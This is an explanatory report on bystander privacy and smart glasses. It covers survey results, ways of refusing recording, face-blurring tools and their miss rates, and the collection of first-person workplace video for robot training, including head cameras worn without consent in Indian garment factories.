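CNIL reports that the 2,128 respondents to the French survey described earlier worried about consent, deepfakes and what happens to the data, and reported feelings ranging from distrust to annoyance. The survey did not compare respondents with wearers.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in China, surveying 293 people as bystanders and 232 as wearers about the same six situations, such as a street, a hospital and a gym. Only 23.3% of those surveyed as wearers had ever used smart glasses, so their answers mostly reflect what potential buyers expect to do. More than 80% of the participants had a degree.

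The table shows what the two groups thought of the recording light and which other signals they would like.

| Opinion | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| The light is sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| Add a sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| Add a clearer visual signal | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| Add alerts on bystanders' phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| Have the wearer tell people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

The figures in the first row may overstate how well the light works, because the researchers had just shown participants where it was and explained what it meant. The paper also reports that only 6.1% of bystanders and 18.5% of wearers thought the light was enough on its own. These percentages probably come from the question about extra signals.

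Meta has rejected the most popular addition, a shutter sound, arguing that one loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical on glasses. South Korea already has a standard for shutter sounds on camera phones. A sound would alert blind people and people facing the other way, but not deaf people. It would also interrupt conversations, and would play 50 times a day for a wearer who asks an assistant 50 questions.

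Bystanders' concern averaged 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, and wearers' concern about affecting bystanders averaged 4.59. The groups disagreed most about the gym, where bystanders wanted control over sharing and a request for consent beforehand much more than wearers were willing to offer them. Even there, wearers rated recording slightly more reasonable than unreasonable, at 4.17.

Depending on the situation, 65–90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. Most would avoid the camera (52–80%), while fewer would ask the wearer to stop (26–51%) or delete the data (31–39%). In the meeting room, 35% would accept the recording, compared with 10–15% elsewhere. The situations were imagined, and people who say they would confront a stranger may not do so.

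### Five ways to refuse

The table compares the main ways a bystander can refuse or avoid recording.

| Method | Who makes the effort | Who gets little or no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking up | The bystander, unless the wearer asks first | People who don't notice, don't dare object or aren't there |
| Gestures | The bystander | Blind people, people who can't make the gesture, anyone out of view |
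| Venue bans | Staff and wearers | People in streets and private homes |
| Radio signals | The bystander, who carries a phone or tag | People without one, and anyone near glasses that ignore the signal |
| Detection apps | The bystander | People without a suitable phone, and people who can't leave |

**Speaking up** needs no technology. In a second study, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten researchers or designers and ten experienced users of camera glasses. Participants consistently preferred talking to each other over using an app. But Calli Schroeder of the campaign group EPIC told CNN that a bystander may not feel safe confronting a stranger. An employee may also not want to confront her boss.

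Bystanders can discuss recording more easily if the wearer raises it first. CNIL advises wearers to inform people nearby, and so does *Smart Glasses: Convenience, but Also Risk*, a leaflet from Poland's data protection authority. Both also tell wearers to get consent before sharing pictures of other people, but by then the pictures have already been taken. If the wearer took them to ask an assistant a question, a company may already have them.

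Asking everyone is realistic in a kitchen but not in a crowd. If it takes ten seconds to ask each person, asking 100 people at a tourist site takes 17 minutes. The chance that everyone agrees also falls quickly. If each person would agree with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* people agree is

*pⁿ*

If each of 20 people in a café had a 90% chance of agreeing to be recorded, all 20 would agree only about 12% of the time. A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore stop most recording in busy places, unless software could remove the people who refused.

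**Gestures** could let people accept or refuse recording from a distance. *Your smart glasses' camera bothers me!* (Koelle, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2018) explored gestures for opting in and out. Wang and colleagues showed participants a version with an open palm for "stop" and a thumbs-up for consent. None of the ten experienced users chose it for public places. One objected that it shifted the burden to the victim.

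A camera also has to film a gesture to recognise it, so it captures the bystander before she can refuse. The glasses could delete those images at once, but she would have to trust that they did. The software might also mistake a wave hello for a refusal, which would merely annoy the wearer. If it missed a real refusal, the bystander would probably never find out.

**Radio signals** could work even if the bystander does not notice the glasses. Her phone would continuously broadcast that she does not want to be recorded, and compliant glasses would not record her. Research systems such as I-Pic and Cardea use this idea. Matching the signal to a person is hard because it does not show which face in the picture belongs to the sender. Glasses could stop recording altogether, but then one person could block everyone's pictures. They could instead compare faces with a description supplied by the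 phone, but this would require biometric data.

A visible marker, such as a QR code on clothing, makes the matching easier because the picture shows it on the person wearing it. *BLINDSPOT* (2025), from researchers at the University of California, Irvine, describes a system that lets bystanders signal their wishes directly to nearby cameras. The system needs no registration, uploaded face or cloud processing, according to Help Net Security's *What if your face could say “don’t record me”?*. The researchers tested it on a Google Pixel phone, which has a much larger battery than a pair of glasses.

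Another design sends a request to each bystander's phone and waits for permission. The experienced users rated it 5.8 out of 7 for privacy but only 2.6 for convenience. Like the other signals, it depends on manufacturers' cooperation. Unless the law requires glasses to obey the signals, a company can ignore them, and bystanders can't tell whether it has.

**Detection apps** work without the manufacturer's cooperation, and several already exist. They typically search for the identifying codes that Bluetooth devices broadcast, and alert the user when a code matches a maker of smart glasses. The user can leave, turn away or ask around. The alert doesn't show whether the glasses are recording, and may not show who is wearing them. On a train, it could be anyone in the carriage. The signal may also come from next door, or from another product by the same company. Google is studying similar alerts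 and is concerned about sending people too many.

**Venue bans** spare bystanders most of the effort of refusing, and they apply before any recording starts. Some venues in New York and London have banned Meta's glasses. Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun* reports that Hamburg's parliament has passed a motion that aims to ban smart glasses on public transport and in swimming pools and saunas. The parties behind it argue that many people have to use public transport every day. This is a good reason to start there, since these passengers can't simply get off to avoid a camera.

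Staff still have to recognise glasses that look ordinary, and a ban at a pool doesn't protect people recorded at home. Glasses could enforce a ban by switching off the camera in certain places. Wang and colleagues' participants rated this idea higher for privacy than the other 11 protections they considered, at 6.0 among users and 6.8 among researchers. But satellite positioning can't distinguish between floors of a building. Payne also warns that wearers might get round such limits and that tracking location creates another privacy problem.

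### Who should have to act first

Most of these methods are opt-out, so the glasses may record anyone who does nothing. That works badly for the absent flatmate, who can't raise a palm or hear an alert. *See Me If You Can* (2026) describes an opt-in protocol, which protects bystanders by default and reveals them in a recording only if they agree. The paper reports discussions of the protocol with 18 wearers and bystanders. An opt-in default puts the effort on wearers and manufacturers, and it protects people who never learn that a recording exists. But it requires software to find every person in the picture, and it may not cover a name on a box of tablets.

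Wearers have a reasonable case against having to ask permission every time they record. Bruna's interviewees valued the glasses because they could film a concert or a landscape without stopping to take out a phone. People who film a street with a phone rarely ask every passer-by either. Bruna also found that people see the glasses as a way to collect evidence in everyday conflicts. A woman who wants to record a man threatening her has good reason not to ask his permission, and a system that let him block her camera with a gesture would protect him instead of her.

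The case is stronger for disabled wearers. One of Bruna's interviewees, a former podiatrist, pointed out how useful spoken descriptions of the surroundings are to people with impaired vision. In July 2026, Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland. For these wearers, an assistant may be the only way to read a sign or letter without asking a stranger. Having to announce every question would draw attention to their disability dozens of times a day.

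Several of the methods above would also fail with a blind wearer. She can't see who is in the picture, so she doesn't know whom to ask, and she would need the glasses to alert her to a raised palm or a sign at the door. The Hamburg authority suggests that a white cane, guide dog or armband often makes blind wearers recognisable, and it counts this in their favour when weighing their interests against a bystander's. But bystanders can't tell from a cane that the wearer's glasses have a camera.

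Blind bystanders can't see the recording light. Shahram Izadi of Google suggested that glasses like his company's could tell a blind wearer when someone nearby has their recording light on. This could work, but a blind person would have to buy and wear camera glasses to learn whether other people's are recording.

A venue could ban camera glasses and make an exception for people who need them. Staff would then have to decide whom to believe, and some disabled visitors would have to explain their condition at the door. The venue could avoid this by lending visitors a reading device that doesn't store pictures, or by having staff read signs and menus aloud, but a blind person who bought the glasses to be independent might not consider that a fair substitute.

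## Blurring, on-device processing and other limits on camera and sound data

Bystanders usually have to make some effort to refuse being recorded. Redaction, which means blurring or removing faces, text or voices, can protect even bystanders who do nothing. So can limits on where a device processes data and how long it keeps them. How well these measures protect people depends partly on when they start, because anyone who handled the recording earlier may already have seen a bystander's face.

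| Stage | Examples | Who may already have the original |
|---|---|---|
| Before capture | No camera, low resolution, a camera that stays off until a trigger | Nobody |
| On the device | Blurring or answering questions on the glasses | The glasses, at least briefly |
| Before upload | Cropping pictures or deleting clips in the phone app | The wearer |
| After storage | Blurring on a server, automatic deletion | The wearer and the company |

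### Limits before capture

The simplest limit is to leave out the camera, as Even Realities did with its G2 glasses, according to Gizmodo. The woman in the kitchen could not use such glasses to find out what was in her jar. A trigger like the one in EgoTrigger reduces the number of pictures, but each picture still shows everyone in view.

Low resolution hides useful details as well as faces. At one metre, a face 16 centimetres wide would be about 270 pixels across in a camera with 30 pixels per degree. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) cites research in which people did no better than chance at recognising unfamiliar faces shown at 10 pixels. To shrink the cook's face that much, the camera would need 27 times fewer pixels in each direction. Letters on the medicine box that were 10 pixels tall would then be less than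 half a pixel tall, and friends or software might still recognise the cook.

A camera can also skip the sensitive part of a scene and record the rest. A single-pixel camera measures light from the scene through a series of patterns, and software computes an image from the results. *Pre-capture Privacy via Adaptive Single-Pixel Imaging* (2024) describes patterns that leave out a car's number plate. Software read 71.5% of the plates in the original images and none in the protected ones, while the score for recognising objects fell only from 0.69 to 0.61. Defocusing the whole picture also hid the plates but lowered that score to 0.25.

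### From a detector to a redacted file

Most redaction starts after the camera has taken a picture, and usually works like this:

1. A neural network searches the picture and draws a rectangle around each possible face, with a score for how confident it is.
2. Software keeps the rectangles that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faces but also blurs more things that are not faces.
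3. It enlarges each rectangle a little, to cover the edges of the face. In video, it may also follow a face from one frame to the next, which saves running the detector on every frame.
4. It fills the area with a solid colour, blurs it or inserts an artificial face.
5. It saves the result as a new file and, if the system is meant to protect bystanders from whoever holds the files, deletes the original.

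The usual method, Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance *r* gets a weight proportional to

exp(−*r*² / 2σ²)

so a larger σ gives a stronger blur. Buettner and colleagues tested whether face recognition could match blurred faces to the originals. With σ at 4% of the picture's width, it matched 49.8% of the faces in one set of recordings and 57.0% in another. In the first set, a much stronger blur, at 30% of the blurred area's longer side, reduced this to 4.0%, or nine faces out of 225. The detector had missed three of those nine altogether. The researchers did not test software trained to reverse blurring. A solid fill leaves such software nothing to work with.

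Redacting the images in a recording doesn't change its other data. According to Meta's *EgoBlur* page, the second generation of the company's blurring tool copies all non-camera streams, including motion and eye tracking, unchanged. Protecting those streams requires the separate gaze and motion defences described earlier.

### How often EgoBlur misses a face

Meta built EgoBlur to blur faces in recordings from its Aria research glasses. Meta's *Project Aria Glasses* explains that the glasses store a recording until the wearer uploads it to Meta for blurring, and that the wearer can delete parts of it first. Meta therefore receives the faces unblurred, so EgoBlur protects bystanders only from the researchers who use the recordings later.

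Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023) measured EgoBlur's *recall*, the share of real faces it finds. Others have since tested EgoBlur on different footage.

| Footage | Tested by | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid participants | Meta | 99.8% |
| Aria, colour camera | Meta | 93.8% |
| Aria, grayscale cameras | Meta | 89.9% |
| Aria, colour camera, dark scenes | Meta | 85.4% |
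| Aria, colour camera, only part of the face in the picture | Meta | 43.0% |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Developers of a rival system | 97.4% |
| Street recordings, default threshold | Buettner and colleagues | 42.7% |
| Street recordings, lower threshold | Buettner and colleagues | 59.9% |

In Meta's test, EgoBlur's recall was between 99.7% and 99.9% for all ten skin tones, but that test used the easiest videos. Partly visible faces are a more serious weakness for glasses, because people constantly enter and leave the picture as the wearer's head turns.

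The street results come from cameras on a car and a small vehicle in a bicycle lane, and some of the faces were behind car windows. Buettner and colleagues also used a stricter standard, counting a face as protected only if the blur covered at least 80% of it. Their 42.7% is therefore a poor estimate for a kitchen, but it shows that a tool can do well on one kind of footage and badly on another. Lowering the threshold protected 60 more of the 349 faces but increased false alarms from three to 148. Another free tool, deface, protected 96.6% of the faces with 414 false alarms, which may be acceptable if the aim is privacy.

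According to its documentation, Meta retrained the face detector for the second generation on 250,000 images, 160,000 of them from Aria Gen 2. The tool's page lists speeds but no recall figure. The detector takes about 21 milliseconds per two-megapixel image on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. At 30 images a second, the ordinary processor would need 45 seconds for each second of video, so glasses need a much lighter detector.

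### Faces left visible in an hour of video

Suppose someone films a street for an hour at 30 images a second, with an average of two faces in each image. The video contains

30 × 3,600 × 2 = 216,000

pictures of faces. If the software misses a share *m* of them, 216,000 × *m* stay visible. An assistant that receives one image a second, as VisionClaw does, would get 7,200 pictures of faces in the same hour. For a person who is in view for ten of those images, the chance of being visible at least once is

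1 − (1 − *m*)¹⁰

if each miss is independent of the others. The table uses miss rates from the tests above.

| Miss rate | Visible faces, 30 images a second | Visible faces, one image a second | Chance that a person in ten images is visible at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 432 | 14 | 2% |
| 2.6% | 5,616 | 187 | 23% |
| 6.2% | 13,392 | 446 | 47% |
| 57.3% | 123,768 | 4,126 | Almost 100% |

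In practice, misses are concentrated on certain people. Software may miss a man in deep shadow in every image but never miss the woman beside him. Fewer people are therefore exposed than the last column suggests, but they are exposed for longer. If software misses a face briefly but finds it just before and just after, it can blur the same spot in the images between. This requires later images, so it works better on saved video than on a question that needs an immediate answer. Face recognition may need only one clear picture, so someone can be identified even when the miss rate is low.

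### Google's redaction for Gemini

Google announced its protections in Izadi's *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (2026), four weeks before its glasses go on sale. The face redaction described earlier applies only to images that Gemini receives with a question. Pogorelec's *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (2026) reports that Google also keeps these images out of AI training, advertising and the user's Gemini history. If the wearer asks about a bird, for example, Google does not store the picture afterwards, according to Stinson's *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public* (2026).

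Faces stay visible in photos the wearer saves, and she could upload one to a face-search service, as the students behind I-XRAY did with pictures from Ray-Ban Metas. Google Play bans apps that use the glasses' camera for real-time facial identification, but that rule applies to developers and cannot stop her from uploading the photo elsewhere. Google's promise about the history covers images, but if Gemini's spoken answer mentions the name on the box of tablets, the text of that answer could remain.

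For sound, Google relies on directional microphones that focus on the wearer's voice by default. This should make the cook's voice quieter, though a loud speakerphone could still be audible. The microphones can't always focus on the wearer, because a wearer who wants a translation needs the assistant to hear the other person.

Pogorelec calls the face redaction and voice focus "design intentions" and advises organisations to test both before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Without a published miss rate, readers can't use the table above to estimate how many faces would reach Gemini.

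### Restoring a face only with consent

Blurring everyone permanently would also ruin pictures of friends who are happy to appear in them. Khawaja, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, built a system called SITARA that blurs every face by default and can restore one later:

1. The glasses blur each face. They also encrypt the original face and an embedding of it, so the wearer's phone receives only the blurred video and data it cannot read.
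2. The phone can place an artificial face over the blur to make the video look more natural.
3. If the wearer wants to restore a face, the phone sends the encrypted embedding and keys to a trusted third party, which looks for a match among people who have registered.
4. If the matching person agrees, the third party releases the key for that face, and the phone restores it.

The system protects people who have not registered by keeping their faces blurred. But anyone who wants to be asked for permission must give a face embedding to the third party, which creates the kind of gallery that face recognition needs. Bystanders also have to trust the third party not to release keys without permission.

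The developers tested SITARA on about 16,500 frames from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. It found 95.3% of the faces, slightly fewer than EgoBlur's 97.4%, but its precision was slightly better. The share it found fell from 99.7% with one face in view to 91.7% with five. The project's code page, SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, lists SITARA's resource use on a Raspberry Pi 4 computer.

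| Mode | Time per clip | Energy per clip |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10.0 seconds | 40 joules |
| Blurring and encryption | 13.7 seconds | 67 joules |
| Blurring, encryption and artificial faces | 22.9 seconds | 112 joules |

If blurring and encryption raised the energy use of a pair of glasses by the same 68%, an hour of battery life would fall to about 36 minutes. Glasses with dedicated AI chips could lose less battery life. Crowds increase the energy needed, since clips with five faces took 48.9 seconds and 243 joules to process.

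*See Me If You Can* reports interviews with nine wearers and nine bystanders who had tried the protocol. Bystanders considered it essential and wanted stronger anonymisation. Wearers appreciated the safeguards but disliked how the videos looked, and wanted to use the protocol only where it seemed relevant. The paper suggests relaxing it in familiar private places such as the wearer's home. If the home is shared, that would weaken protection for the people the wearer records most often.

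With *BLINDSPOT*, the signalling system described earlier, bystanders can use a gesture, a small light or a radio tag to ask the device to blur or unblur their face. The device checks that the signal comes from the person whose face it would change, so a stranger can't unblur the cook's face.

### Recognising people whose faces are blurred

Software can also recognise people by their clothes, build and way of walking. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) reports that blurring faces had a "surprisingly small" effect on software that matches pictures of the same person across cameras.

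*MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers the whole body with a grey rectangle. In a test on video of 20 people, software identified 38.2% correctly from the original outlines and 10.9% from the rectangles, where guessing would score 11.1%. An older method that draws an artificial person inside the original outline lowered accuracy only to 37.1%.

MIRAGE can also replace the rectangle with an artificial person who moves roughly as the real one did. To do this, it sends a simplified skeleton to a server, and the skeleton's movements can reveal who the person is. Software trained on unaltered skeletons identified the person in 90.3% of walking sequences from 50 people. MIRAGE changes the skeleton's body proportions and smooths its movements, which reduced this to 26.2% even when the researchers retrained the software on the altered data. That is still far above the 1.9% expected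 from guessing.

Even a rectangle protects only the people the software detects. MIRAGE detected 97.6% of people when the researchers mostly counted the intended subjects of each clip, but 87.4% when they counted everyone visible. The EgoBlur figure for Ray-Ban Metas also comes from the narrower count, so it may overstate how well EgoBlur detects people in the background. The rectangles covered 98.5% of each person's pixels on average, but 87.8% when the wearer moved her head quickly.

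None of these methods hides a voice. Viewers can also recognise someone from the place and the people around them. If a grey rectangle covers a man cooking in his own flat while his daughter calls him Dad, anyone who knows the household can tell who he is. To prevent this, software would have to alter the voices, remove the words and disguise the room, which would leave little of the recording.

### How redaction affects an assistant's answers

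No published test seems to compare a wearable assistant's answers with and without redaction. The closest evidence is from Buettner and colleagues, who measured how well pose-analysis software's results on anonymised pictures agreed with its results on the originals. For points on the head, agreement was 22.1% after blurring and 69.7% after replacing heads with artificial ones. People were slightly easier to identify with artificial heads (6.2%) than with blurring (4.0%).

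The effect of blurring faces on an assistant should depend on the question. Blurring the cook's face doesn't affect a question about what is in the jar, but it would matter to a blind wearer who asks whether the cook is smiling. EgoMonth's results with hidden faces don't test this, because the researchers wrote the questions after hiding the faces and so left out any that required seeing a face.

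Redacting text is harder because the wearer often needs it. Software that blurred all writing would protect the absent flatmate whose name is on a medicine box, but it would also make labels unreadable. *VisGuardian* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets wearers control groups of objects in the camera's view at home, so a wearer could hide medicines and leave food visible. The flatmate's privacy would still depend on the wearer thinking to hide the medicines and choosing to do so.

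According to *EvaluatAR* (Bukhari, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), such protections are hard to test partly because the testing methods rely on people and take a lot of work.

### Local processing, summaries, encryption and deletion

**On-device models** can answer a question without sending the picture to a company. This would keep it from contractors such as those in Nairobi, but not from the wearer or anyone who can unlock her phone. HTC says its Vive Eagle glasses store everything locally, but virtual.reality.news' *HTC Smart Glasses Privacy Features Protect Wearers Only* objects that this mainly reassures the wearer. Data stored locally may also still be processed elsewhere. In the simulation of Aria Gen 2 described earlier, the object-recognition models were too large for the glasses.

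**Keeping only text summaries** removes faces, voices and any background detail the summary leaves out. But a summary can still record that a named flatmate takes epilepsy tablets, and text is easier to search than video. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because if the software writes that the wrong flatmate took the scissors, there is no video to check.

**Encryption** protects data on the glasses and on the way to a server, but the server normally has to decrypt a picture to answer a question about it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute are designed to keep the data private even then, by processing it in a specially secured environment. Pogorelec reports that Google's glasses do not use its version yet. Neither system would stop the wearer from asking what her flatmate's tablets are for and learning that the flatmate has epilepsy.

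**Automatic deletion** limits how much data a hacker, an employee or a court can obtain at any one time. If a wearer asks 50 questions a day, each with a picture, a company that deletes pictures after a day holds about 50 of them, while one that keeps them for 18 months holds about 27,000. Deletion has to cover every copy, including those that reviewers or other apps received, as well as embeddings and transcripts. It doesn't remove photos the wearer has already posted, and a model trained on the pictures before they were deleted may retain some of their content.

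## Recording in workplaces and homes

Automatic deletion limits how much data a company holds, but it gives nobody a say in whether the recording happens. People have the least say where they can't easily leave. A customer can walk out of a café when someone with camera glasses sits down at the next table. To avoid being recorded, a tailor whose supervisor hands her a head camera would have to leave her job, and the cook in the shared kitchen would have to move out. If either of them says yes, or says nothing, it is hard to tell whether they agree or just have no alternative.

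An employee may agree to be recorded for fear of losing shifts or a supervisor's goodwill, and a cleaner may agree for fear of losing a client. A partner may agree to avoid an argument. Young children can't judge what they are agreeing to, and guests who don't know about the camera can't object to it.

### Glasses that help workers can also measure them

Companies used smart glasses at work long before multimodal assistants existed. Zhang and colleagues describe how Google adapted Glass for manufacturing, logistics and field service, with a small display, hands-free input and software for particular tasks. The table shows what wearable cameras typically record in four kinds of work and what an employer could learn from the recordings.

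| Work | What the device records | Main use | What an employer could also measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote repair | The job and the conversation with an expert | Advice while both hands are busy | Time per step, mistakes, requests for help |
| Warehouse picking | Labels, shelves and the worker's route | Directions to the next item | Items per hour, pauses |
| Health care | Patients, screens and conversations | Notes, or advice from a colleague elsewhere | Time with each patient, missed steps |
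| Policing | Encounters with the public | Evidence of what happened | The officer's conduct |

Evidence of benefits is mixed. The logistics company DHL reported in 2015 that smart glasses made warehouse picking 25% more efficient, but the figure comes from its own three-week pilot, in which ten workers used the glasses. In a randomised trial of police body cameras with 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) found no statistically significant effect on the use of force or on complaints. A recording can still settle what happened in a disputed encounter, even if cameras don't change the averages.

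An assistant has to judge work in order to improve it, so helping workers is hard to separate from measuring them. For each mistake in the HoloAssist recordings, Wang and colleagues had annotators note whether the instructor corrected it, the participant did, or nobody did. A repair assistant would need to make similar judgements to know when to speak. If it stored them under the technician's name, the employer would have a list of the technician's mistakes, including those fixed within seconds. Most of the mistakes that HoloAssist's hands-only model flagged were false alarms, so the list could also include work that was done correctly.

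Workers sometimes start the recording themselves. Bruna's interviewees gave the example of someone filming a dull shift stacking supermarket shelves to share online. Such a video also shows colleagues and customers, and in a hospital it might show patients. A patient who needs treatment can't easily leave, and the worker's agreement to wear the glasses doesn't cover the patient. Luxembourg's data protection authority, in *Smart glasses: data protection and respect of privacy*, tells wearers to follow their employer's rules and notes that the legal exemption for family use is unlikely to cover filming employees or customers.

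### Head cameras in two garment factories

Some employers have asked workers to wear cameras that don't help the workers. In late March and early April 2026, tailors and other staff at two garment factories near Delhi wore head cameras from Egolab.AI, a start-up that sells first-person video for training robots. One factory belongs to Pearl Global Industries, whose customers include Zara and Gap, and the other to an unconnected company, Pearl Apparel. openDemocracy interviewed 20 workers for an investigation that The Wire republished as *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back*.

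Employers had not told any of the 20 workers why they were wearing the cameras. At Pearl Apparel, human resources staff said that customers would see the quality of the work and place more orders. Senior managers had not told the staff the purpose of the footage either, so they also told workers that it would train future employees. A young tailor and his friends opened the cameras and put the memory cards into their phones. They found three-minute clips that showed their hands and their work, with sound of everything they had said. Presumably, anyone else who had a card could have watched the clips too.

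Egolab promised in its sales presentation that workers "opt in voluntarily" and could withdraw at any time. But in Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, workers at Pearl Global said that nobody had asked for their consent, either aloud or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had obtained consent "in our own way" and did not explain further. At Pearl Apparel, one woman took the camera off because it hurt her head, and her supervisor repeatedly told her to put it back on.

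In return for the footage, Egolab offered factories free reports on their workers' efficiency. A sample report compared the "best worker" with the "worst worker" and listed staff idle time as 2.2 hours a day, at a cost of about 33,000 rupees in lost output. It also reported that people from other stations had gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30 pm. People could therefore end up in a report about idleness without wearing a camera.

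According to Scroll, staff wrote down each camera's serial number next to the wearer's factory ID, which would make it easy to match results to names. Neither investigation reports that managers disciplined anyone over the footage. But senior managers at Pearl Apparel expected an analysis, since they complained that it would be impossible if people kept taking the cameras off. The method could also misjudge workers, because software that counts talking as socialising may classify a tailor as idle for asking a colleague how to finish a seam.

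The workers quietly resisted by switching the cameras off, or by removing them to go to the toilet and not putting them back on. One said he couldn't speak to his wife while wearing the device because it could pick up their conversation. A manager told openDemocracy that no worker wore it for a full eight-hour shift. Both factories stopped using the cameras after about two weeks. The companies did not explain their decision, and there were strikes over pay in the area at the same time, so it is unclear how much the workers' resistance contributed.

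A video of workers wearing such cameras caused an outcry in India in April, but the practice continued. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a factory in the southern city of Karur. By October, the factory had told her to wear a camera three times. She learned from NPR's reporter that the footage was for training robots.

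Companies that collect such video say they have permission from factory managers and pay the businesses, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*. A manager can allow filming in the building, but the companies still need to ask the people who will wear the cameras.

Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, told Scroll that individual consent is the wrong starting point, and she argues for collective data rights. A robot can learn from one tailor's hands about as well as from another's, and the job losses could fall on tailors who never wore a camera. A union could negotiate an agreement that bans performance reports or secures a share of the income, which one tailor could hardly achieve by refusing to wear a camera. The agreement should still let each worker refuse, because a majority vote doesn't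 make a camera less intrusive for someone who objects to it.

### What people earn for first-person video

Other people choose to record themselves for money. Robot developers want this video because it shows how hands grip, turn and move objects, which ordinary internet videos rarely show from the right angle. The companies' own figures suggest rapid growth. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, founded by two former Meta researchers, says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of its new platform. The company's camera weighs less than 45 grams and attaches to the head, chest or wrist. Another company, Micro1, has about 4,000 people filming in homes across 71 countries, according to Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. They send in more than 160,000 hours a month, or about 40 hours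 each.

The table compares five groups of wearers. The Indian housework figure comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*.

| Wearer | Pay for recording | What the wearer knew | Who else may be in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles resident doing chores at home | $80 for two hours | The footage trains robots | Household, visitors |
| Indian woman doing housework at home | 250 rupees an hour, just over $2 | The footage trains robots | Household, visitors |
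| Trader in a Bengaluru market | 300 rupees an hour, soon cut to 200 or less | The robots might one day do the trader's work | Customers |
| Tailor near Delhi | A carton of mango drink | No clear explanation | Colleagues |
| Packer in Karur | No extra pay mentioned, on a wage of $90 a month | Nothing, until a reporter told her | Colleagues |

Yang gives a range of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region, but the rates in India are lower and the Los Angeles rate, $40, is twice the maximum. Customers pay more for footage from American homes because they expect to sell robots there first. The advertised rate can overstate what people earn. Azzam and Samra Ahmed, a couple in Pasadena, received nothing for a cooking video because steam had blocked the picture, according to The Star's *Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies* (2026). The founder of Objectways, an Indian data company,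 told CNN that only about half of the footage he receives is usable. If a company didn't pay for half of the video someone recorded, that person would earn $20 an hour instead of $40.

The traders in Bengaluru worked for Instawork, the American staffing company that also recruited in Los Angeles. Kava (2026) reports in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that the company gave them iPhones on headbands and explained the project aloud, but nobody signed a contract. The traders therefore had no document to cite when the rate fell within days. Instawork said contributors review the rate before accepting work, and can withdraw and ask it to delete their data. None of the traders Kava interviewed had heard of this process.

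Many people still find the arrangement attractive. The Ahmeds each earned $1,200 for chores they would have done anyway, and saved it. A tailor in the Bengaluru market also took the money, though she said that training a robot that might replace her "doesn't feel okay."

Clifton Rosario, a vice president of the All India Central Council of Trade Unions, told Kava that such agreement doesn't settle the matter, since India's Supreme Court has recognised poverty as a form of compulsion. Applied strictly, this argument would cast doubt on a worker's agreement to almost any badly paid job. His demand for a written contract and full disclosure is easier to defend. The traders could still accept the work, and would have a way to challenge a pay cut or have their video deleted.

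### Other people in the footage

The wearer or the wearer's employer is paid, but the video also shows people who receive nothing. One trader's camera filmed customers handing money across his counter. Shao notes that recordings for Memories.ai may capture coworkers and passers-by. The company's software describes what happens at each moment of a video so that developers can search for an action. This could make a customer who appears for a few seconds in an hour of footage much easier to find.

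Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. This would protect bystanders from the buyers, but not from Egolab or someone with the memory card.

Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* shows what such footage can look like once a company publishes it. Build AI, which later bought Egolab, released 100,405 hours of video of manual labour. At an average of 7.06 hours each, this comes to about 14,000 workers. The dataset has no sound, which removes conversations and names spoken aloud. Its resolution is also low, at 456 × 256 pixels. In the sample camera settings on the dataset's page, one radian (about 57 degrees) near the centre of the picture covers roughly 138 pixels. A face 16 centimetres wide at a distance of one metre would therefore measure

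138 × 0.16 / 1 ≈ 22 pixels

and at two metres about 11, close to the size at which people in the research described earlier could no longer recognise unfamiliar faces. Strangers would have trouble identifying someone across the workshop, but a colleague at the next machine might be recognisable, especially to people who know the factory.

The files use numbers instead of names and are sorted into a folder for each factory, with a subfolder for each worker. Anyone who recognises a worker in one clip can find that person's other recordings in the same subfolder. The dataset's page describes the camera, the file format and the licence in detail but does not mention consent.

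### Does consent to a study cover a product?

Academic researchers usually work under stricter rules. An ethics board approved HoloAssist before recording began. Participants signed consent forms and received an information sheet, and Wang and colleagues report that they were "fully aware of the data capture process and future usage". Most of the recording took place in offices and laboratories, and the researchers were able to avoid filming faces because they chose the rooms and tasks. Someone who wears an assistant all day can't keep other people out of view as easily.

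Ego4D, a much larger collection of everyday first-person video, covered less controlled settings. Its researchers either recorded in closed settings where the participants had given informed consent, or blurred faces and other identifying details in video from public places. EgoLife reduced the imbalance between wearer and bystander by having all six housemates wear glasses and record each other. But if a housemate had wanted to leave the study on the fourth day, deleting his own video would not have removed him from the other five housemates' recordings of the first three days.

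Consent to a study should not automatically count as consent to commercial training. Someone who agreed to help researchers study assistants might object to helping a company build a robot for her own trade. Zhang and colleagues note that robotics researchers increasingly learn from first-person recordings of people, so such reuse is realistic. Whether HoloAssist's consent forms allow it depends on their wording on future use.

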